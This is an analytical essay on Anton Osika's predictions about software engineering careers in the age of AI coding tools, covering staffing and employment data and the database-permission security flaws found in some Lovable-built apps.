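Osika was optimistic about engineers' prospects for the next few years but much more pessimistic about the longer term. In November 2024 he told the AIAW Podcast that everyone would become a manager of AIs, and that engineers would be especially good at it because they understand the technical side. When Anders Arpteg suggested that someone who knew the fundamentals of several disciplines should be safe, Osika replied, "No one is safe." He expected to become unemployable himself, maybe in his lifetime.

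Arpteg had asked about engineering roles in five years, so the first answer is a forecast for about 2029. The only time frame for the second is Osika's lifetime.

### The advice for the next few years

Osika called the AI revolution largely "the rise of the generalist". He described a generalist as someone who understands how things work and can tell good results from bad ones, as an art director does. He advised engineers to learn how product managers think, how to build something users want, and perhaps some marketing and sales. He said this would make them safer "in the interim".

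He then made an exception for strange niches, such as moving old systems written in COBOL (a programming language from 1959) to something newer, which he said could pay well for a long time. Often, a mistake in an old system is expensive and few people know what might break. That is also why he told Sana in 2026 that complicated live products still need "proper software engineers".

The Lenny's Newsletter summary of his March 2025 interview also says that the main bottleneck is moving from being able to build a product to knowing what to build, and that taste, understanding users and defining problems clearly are becoming more valuable than pure coding skill. Lovable looked for generalists with one "superpower", strong raw ability and a preference for speed over process, and tried candidates out on real work for a day to a week. The summary recommends spending a full week solving one real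 problem with AI tools.

The advice is harder to follow for people who have not started yet. Osika told the AIAW hosts that young people should surround themselves with smart, more experienced colleagues. A few years earlier they could have done that by joining a technology company, but he was no longer sure, because "tech is not hiring so much". He suggested finding very smart people their own age and perhaps founding a startup with them, although these colleagues would lack the experience he had recommended.

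### One person and a very large AI system

Osika said that in the long run the ideal company would be "one human and a huge AI system", and that adding anything to it would make it worse, "if that works". He reasoned that teams of people are complicated, and that if a machine could solve a problem as well and as fast as a team, the customer would prefer the machine.

He illustrated this with a product manager whose tasks are automated one at a time, from simple reports to tasks that need a language model. Osika said nothing would then be left of the manager's working day.

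The exercise works only if somebody can list the whole job in advance. A product manager may notice that the weekly report has been measuring the wrong thing, which nobody would have put on the list. Coordinating with colleagues takes time, but colleagues also catch each other's mistakes, and a one-person company loses that.

Henrik Göthberg, the other host, asked how to organize a company that was only 1% of the way there. Osika said to find the current bottleneck and fix it, and that the solution would often be to "add a new person". When Arpteg brought up the bets on when a one-person company would first be worth a billion dollars, Osika said Lovable was building the tool to make that possible.

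Osika was relaxed about what would happen to everyone else. He used a friend's phrase, "fully automated luxury communism", to mean that society would take care of everyone, and people would spend time with friends and on hobbies. He thought some jobs would remain, mostly in expressing and combining what humans like. He mentioned government and influencers, the latter because audiences would know that an AI celebrity doesn't think and feel as they do. He said people would keep founding companies "for quite a long time, but not forever".

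Osika did not explain who would pay for this. His rival Amjad Masad, the chief executive of Replit, was blunter about the transition in a 2026 Platformer interview, *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*. He expected more jobs overall but smaller companies, and was "100 percent sure" that companies would lay people off. He thought it cruel to tell someone in their 50s to retrain, and wanted governments to deal with the problem.

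By 2026 Osika was describing a similar future in gentler terms. He told Sana that AI was an industrial revolution in access to "cognitive labor", which would free people from keeping existing companies running and let them choose which problems to solve. He seems to have kept his long-run forecast, and the biggest change was in his audience. In 2024 he was answering questions about careers. By 2026 he was often talking to executives who decide which of their employees may build software, so his time scale shortened to what a company could do that year.

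### Builders and product engineers

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, made a bolder forecast in February 2026. Munis (2026), in *It's going to be painful for a lot of people*, quotes him predicting that by the end of the year everyone would be a product manager and would code. He also expected the title "software engineer" to start to disappear and "builder" to replace it.

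Cherny was partly generalizing from his own work. Claude Code had written all his code for months, and he hadn't edited a line by hand since November. Everyone on his team coded, including the finance person. He compared programmers to scribes after the invention of printing, who could give up copying and do more interesting work on books. He said engineers still had to understand the underlying principles, but that this wouldn't matter in a year or two.

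He also still checked the code for correctness and safety, especially in programs with many users. So Cherny and Osika mostly agreed about what engineers had to do in 2026, but they differed on how long engineers would have to keep doing it.

The year is nearly over, and companies still use the title. In September 2026 Lovable announced that it had bought a company called Sutro, and that Sutro's founder and "three Sutro engineers" would join. The work itself has changed more. Masad says that most engineers no longer look at code, and that Replit's own engineers look at it only when they are about to deploy it. Osika and Masad both sell coding agents, and their own companies are probably among the fastest to adopt them.

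In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Seldo (2026) argues that the profession will survive even if agents take over all the technical work. Seldo assumes that agents, which are good at writing code but mediocre at reviewing, testing, deploying and monitoring it, will learn to do the rest, and that there is no limit to how much software people need. Dentists, schools and government departments have terrible websites because they can't afford better ones, and many small businesses run on a spreadsheet and a group chat. If software becomes cheap, they will want much more of it. Someone will still have to work out what they want, which Seldo thinks cannot be automated. Seldo calls this work product engineering and puts the pay at $240,000.

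Aslanyan (2026), in *The State of AI and Software Engineering*, similarly argues that expertise gains value as code gets cheaper.

Seldo's product engineer does much the same work as Osika's generalist, but Seldo and Osika disagree about whether AI will eventually do that work too. Osika told Cognitive Revolution in January 2025 that AIs would "read our minds, basically", by becoming extremely good at predicting what people want. If he is right, product engineering will last longer than other engineering work, but it will still be temporary.

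Osika learned from early versions of Lovable that people often discover what they want only when they react to something. Seldo could use this as a good reply, since no system can detect a preference that doesn't exist yet. But it only shows that the customer is hard to remove, because an agent could show a dentist three booking pages and see which one the dentist likes, with no engineer involved.

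### What the staffing and employment figures show

Lovable is a natural place to look for the one-person company, since its staff use the tool it makes. It had 15 people when its recurring revenue reached $10 million in early 2025. Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, reports 146 employees and more than $500 million in recurring revenue in June 2026. Revenue grew about fiftyfold and staff about tenfold, so revenue per employee rose from roughly $0.7 million to $3.4 million.

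That is a very small staff for so much revenue, though revenue per employee also rises when a popular subscription gains customers. The staff has also grown by 131 people. So far Lovable has followed Osika's practical advice about bottlenecks, but it is still far from his ideal company.

The user figures fit his claim that people outside engineering want to build software. In January 2025 Osika said that about 25% of users fell into each of four levels of coding experience, from none to a lot. Lovable reported in June 2026 that 80% of its builders are non-technical. This may not be much of a change, because someone with "a bit" of experience in the first survey could count as non-technical in the second. Lovable also reported that eight in ten users plan to make money from what they build. That figure measures users' plans rather than their earnings, and nobody outside the company has audited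 the data.

Among developers generally, the clearest damage so far has been to junior jobs. In their 2025 paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by July 2025, while employment of older developers held up much better. Seldo looked at labor statistics in July 2026 and found a similar split, with the market for junior programmers "savaged" and the market for senior programmers growing.

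Some of the fall would probably have happened without AI, because interest rates rose in 2022 and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The economists tried to allow for this by comparing young workers with others at the same firms, and still found that the young workers did worse in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The pattern fits Osika's short-term forecast, in which people who can judge an AI's work gain and people who mainly write code lose. But senior engineers learned to judge code partly by writing it for years in junior jobs. If companies stop offering those jobs, fewer people will have the judgment that Osika says live products need.

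### People close to the problem

At Dreamforce in September 2026, Osika said that people with expertise who are close to a problem should build the software for it, "not people with certain types of certifications". According to Constantin, he meant people in departments such as marketing, finance and human resources as well as engineers. Osika said that 55% of Lovable's customers and users had more than 11 years of work experience.

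In 2024, Osika was telling engineers to become generalists. His emphasis later shifted to telling specialists in other fields that they could do some of an engineer's work. Engineers who learn what the business needs and business experts who learn to direct the AI end up doing the same job.

Osika gave Sana the example of a global real estate company with 80,000 agents and hundreds of websites. He said its vice president of marketing moved the sites to Lovable and replaced their chatbots, saving $2 million and cutting the time it took to learn something new from a year to days or a week.

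*How to lead a company where ambition has somewhere to go* (Caughey, 2026), by Lovable's chief people officer, gives a smaller and more convincing example. The company's front desk coordinator built its visitor check-in system, which alerts hosts, handles confidentiality agreements and counts guests so that the office can order enough lunch. The coordinator already knew where visitors got stuck, which an engineer would have had to ask about. Caughey also writes that skill with AI tools alone was a poor guide to who would build something useful, so Lovable now looks for curiosity and expert judgment in a candidate's own field.

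The case for domain experts building software is strong when an application is small, has few users and does little harm if it fails. The check-in system already goes a bit beyond that, because it stores visitors' names and signed agreements. An application that holds other people's data starts to resemble the live products that Osika leaves to engineers, and a builder can reach that point by pressing "publish".

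### How a missing rule exposes data

Many Lovable applications store their data with Supabase, an outside database service. The application runs in the visitor's browser and can request data directly from the database. Each request includes a key that identifies the application. This key is public by design, and anyone can find it using the browser's developer tools.

The protection has to come from rules inside the database, known as row-level security. A rule might let users read only their own bookings. The database checks every request against that rule, whoever sends it.

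Suppose a gym owner builds a booking page without a database rule limiting which bookings each customer can read. When Maria logs in, the page requests and shows only her bookings, so the owner could test it for a week and never see the fault. But anyone can copy the request, remove Maria's name and get every customer's bookings. If the rules for making changes are missing too, a stranger could also edit or delete the bookings.

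In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked at Replit, found this weakness in an application built with Lovable and reported it to the company. He and a colleague then scanned 1,645 applications from Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them, about 10%, outsiders could access data that should have been protected, including names, email addresses, financial information and secret keys for other services. Palmer published the finding in May, and it was added to the public catalog of software flaws as CVE-2025-48757.

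Palmer worked for a competitor, but other people could check the result. The sample was not random, so 10% is not a reliable estimate for all Lovable applications. Some applications in the sample may have had no database to expose, in which case the share among those with databases would be higher. The sample also dates from early 2025, before Agent Mode.

Lovable had added a security scan in April. Palmer objected that it checked whether access rules existed, not whether they worked, so a rule that let everyone read everything could pass. The company said it had become much better at building secure applications but was not yet where it wanted to be. It also disputed the catalog entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data.

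That may be a reasonable legal position, but it fits badly with a product for people who cannot code, because the gym owner can accept responsibility for a database rule without knowing that such rules exist.

Two incidents in 2026 were of a different kind. In February the entrepreneur Taimur Khan reported 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical by his count, in an application hosted by Lovable. The application exposed data on more than 18,000 people. One of its checks worked backwards, blocking users who had logged in and admitting those who had not. Lovable replied that it offers a free security scan before publication and that users decide whether to act on the results.

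In April a security researcher showed that someone with a free account could read the source code and AI chats of other users' public projects. Lovable first denied a data breach and said that public code was meant to be visible. It then acknowledged that a change to its own servers in February had accidentally reopened access to the chats. Professional engineers made that mistake in a complicated product with millions of users, which supports Osika's view of how hard such changes are. It also shows that certificates do not prevent leaks.

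### "Way past vibes"

At Dreamforce, Osika answered the security critics by saying, "We're way past vibes." His examples were of businesses using the software, including a tool built on Lovable in 300 McDonald's restaurants in the Nordics. They are good evidence that AI-built software has moved beyond weekend experiments, but they don't show much about whether it is secure, since the gym's booking page would also have had satisfied users.

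Fabian Hedin said the same month that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use Lovable, often after staff found it themselves, as Constantin reported. Those employees may have been building with company data before the security team had heard of the product, let alone checked it.

Osika told Sana that it was becoming quite easy to make software secure. He said businesses would adapt templates that many others had tested, and a chief information officer could control what employees built and which data they connected.

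Central controls should help a lot, because a company can stop an employee from connecting a payroll database to an experiment. Templates help less once people start changing them. A tested booking system may have the right rules for bookings, but if the gym owner asks for a page listing customers' injuries, the new table needs its own rule.

Masad goes further than Osika and says security is "no longer a big issue", because agents are close to being better than people at writing secure code and scanning for flaws. This is plausible for a missing access rule. An agent can create two test users, log in as one, try to read the other's bookings, and repeat the test after every change.

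Deciding who should have access is harder to automate. A clinic's receptionist probably needs to see appointment times but not a therapist's notes, and a visiting doctor may need the notes for only one patient. The clinic's manager knows this better than an outside engineer would, but may not realize that someone has to turn it into rules.
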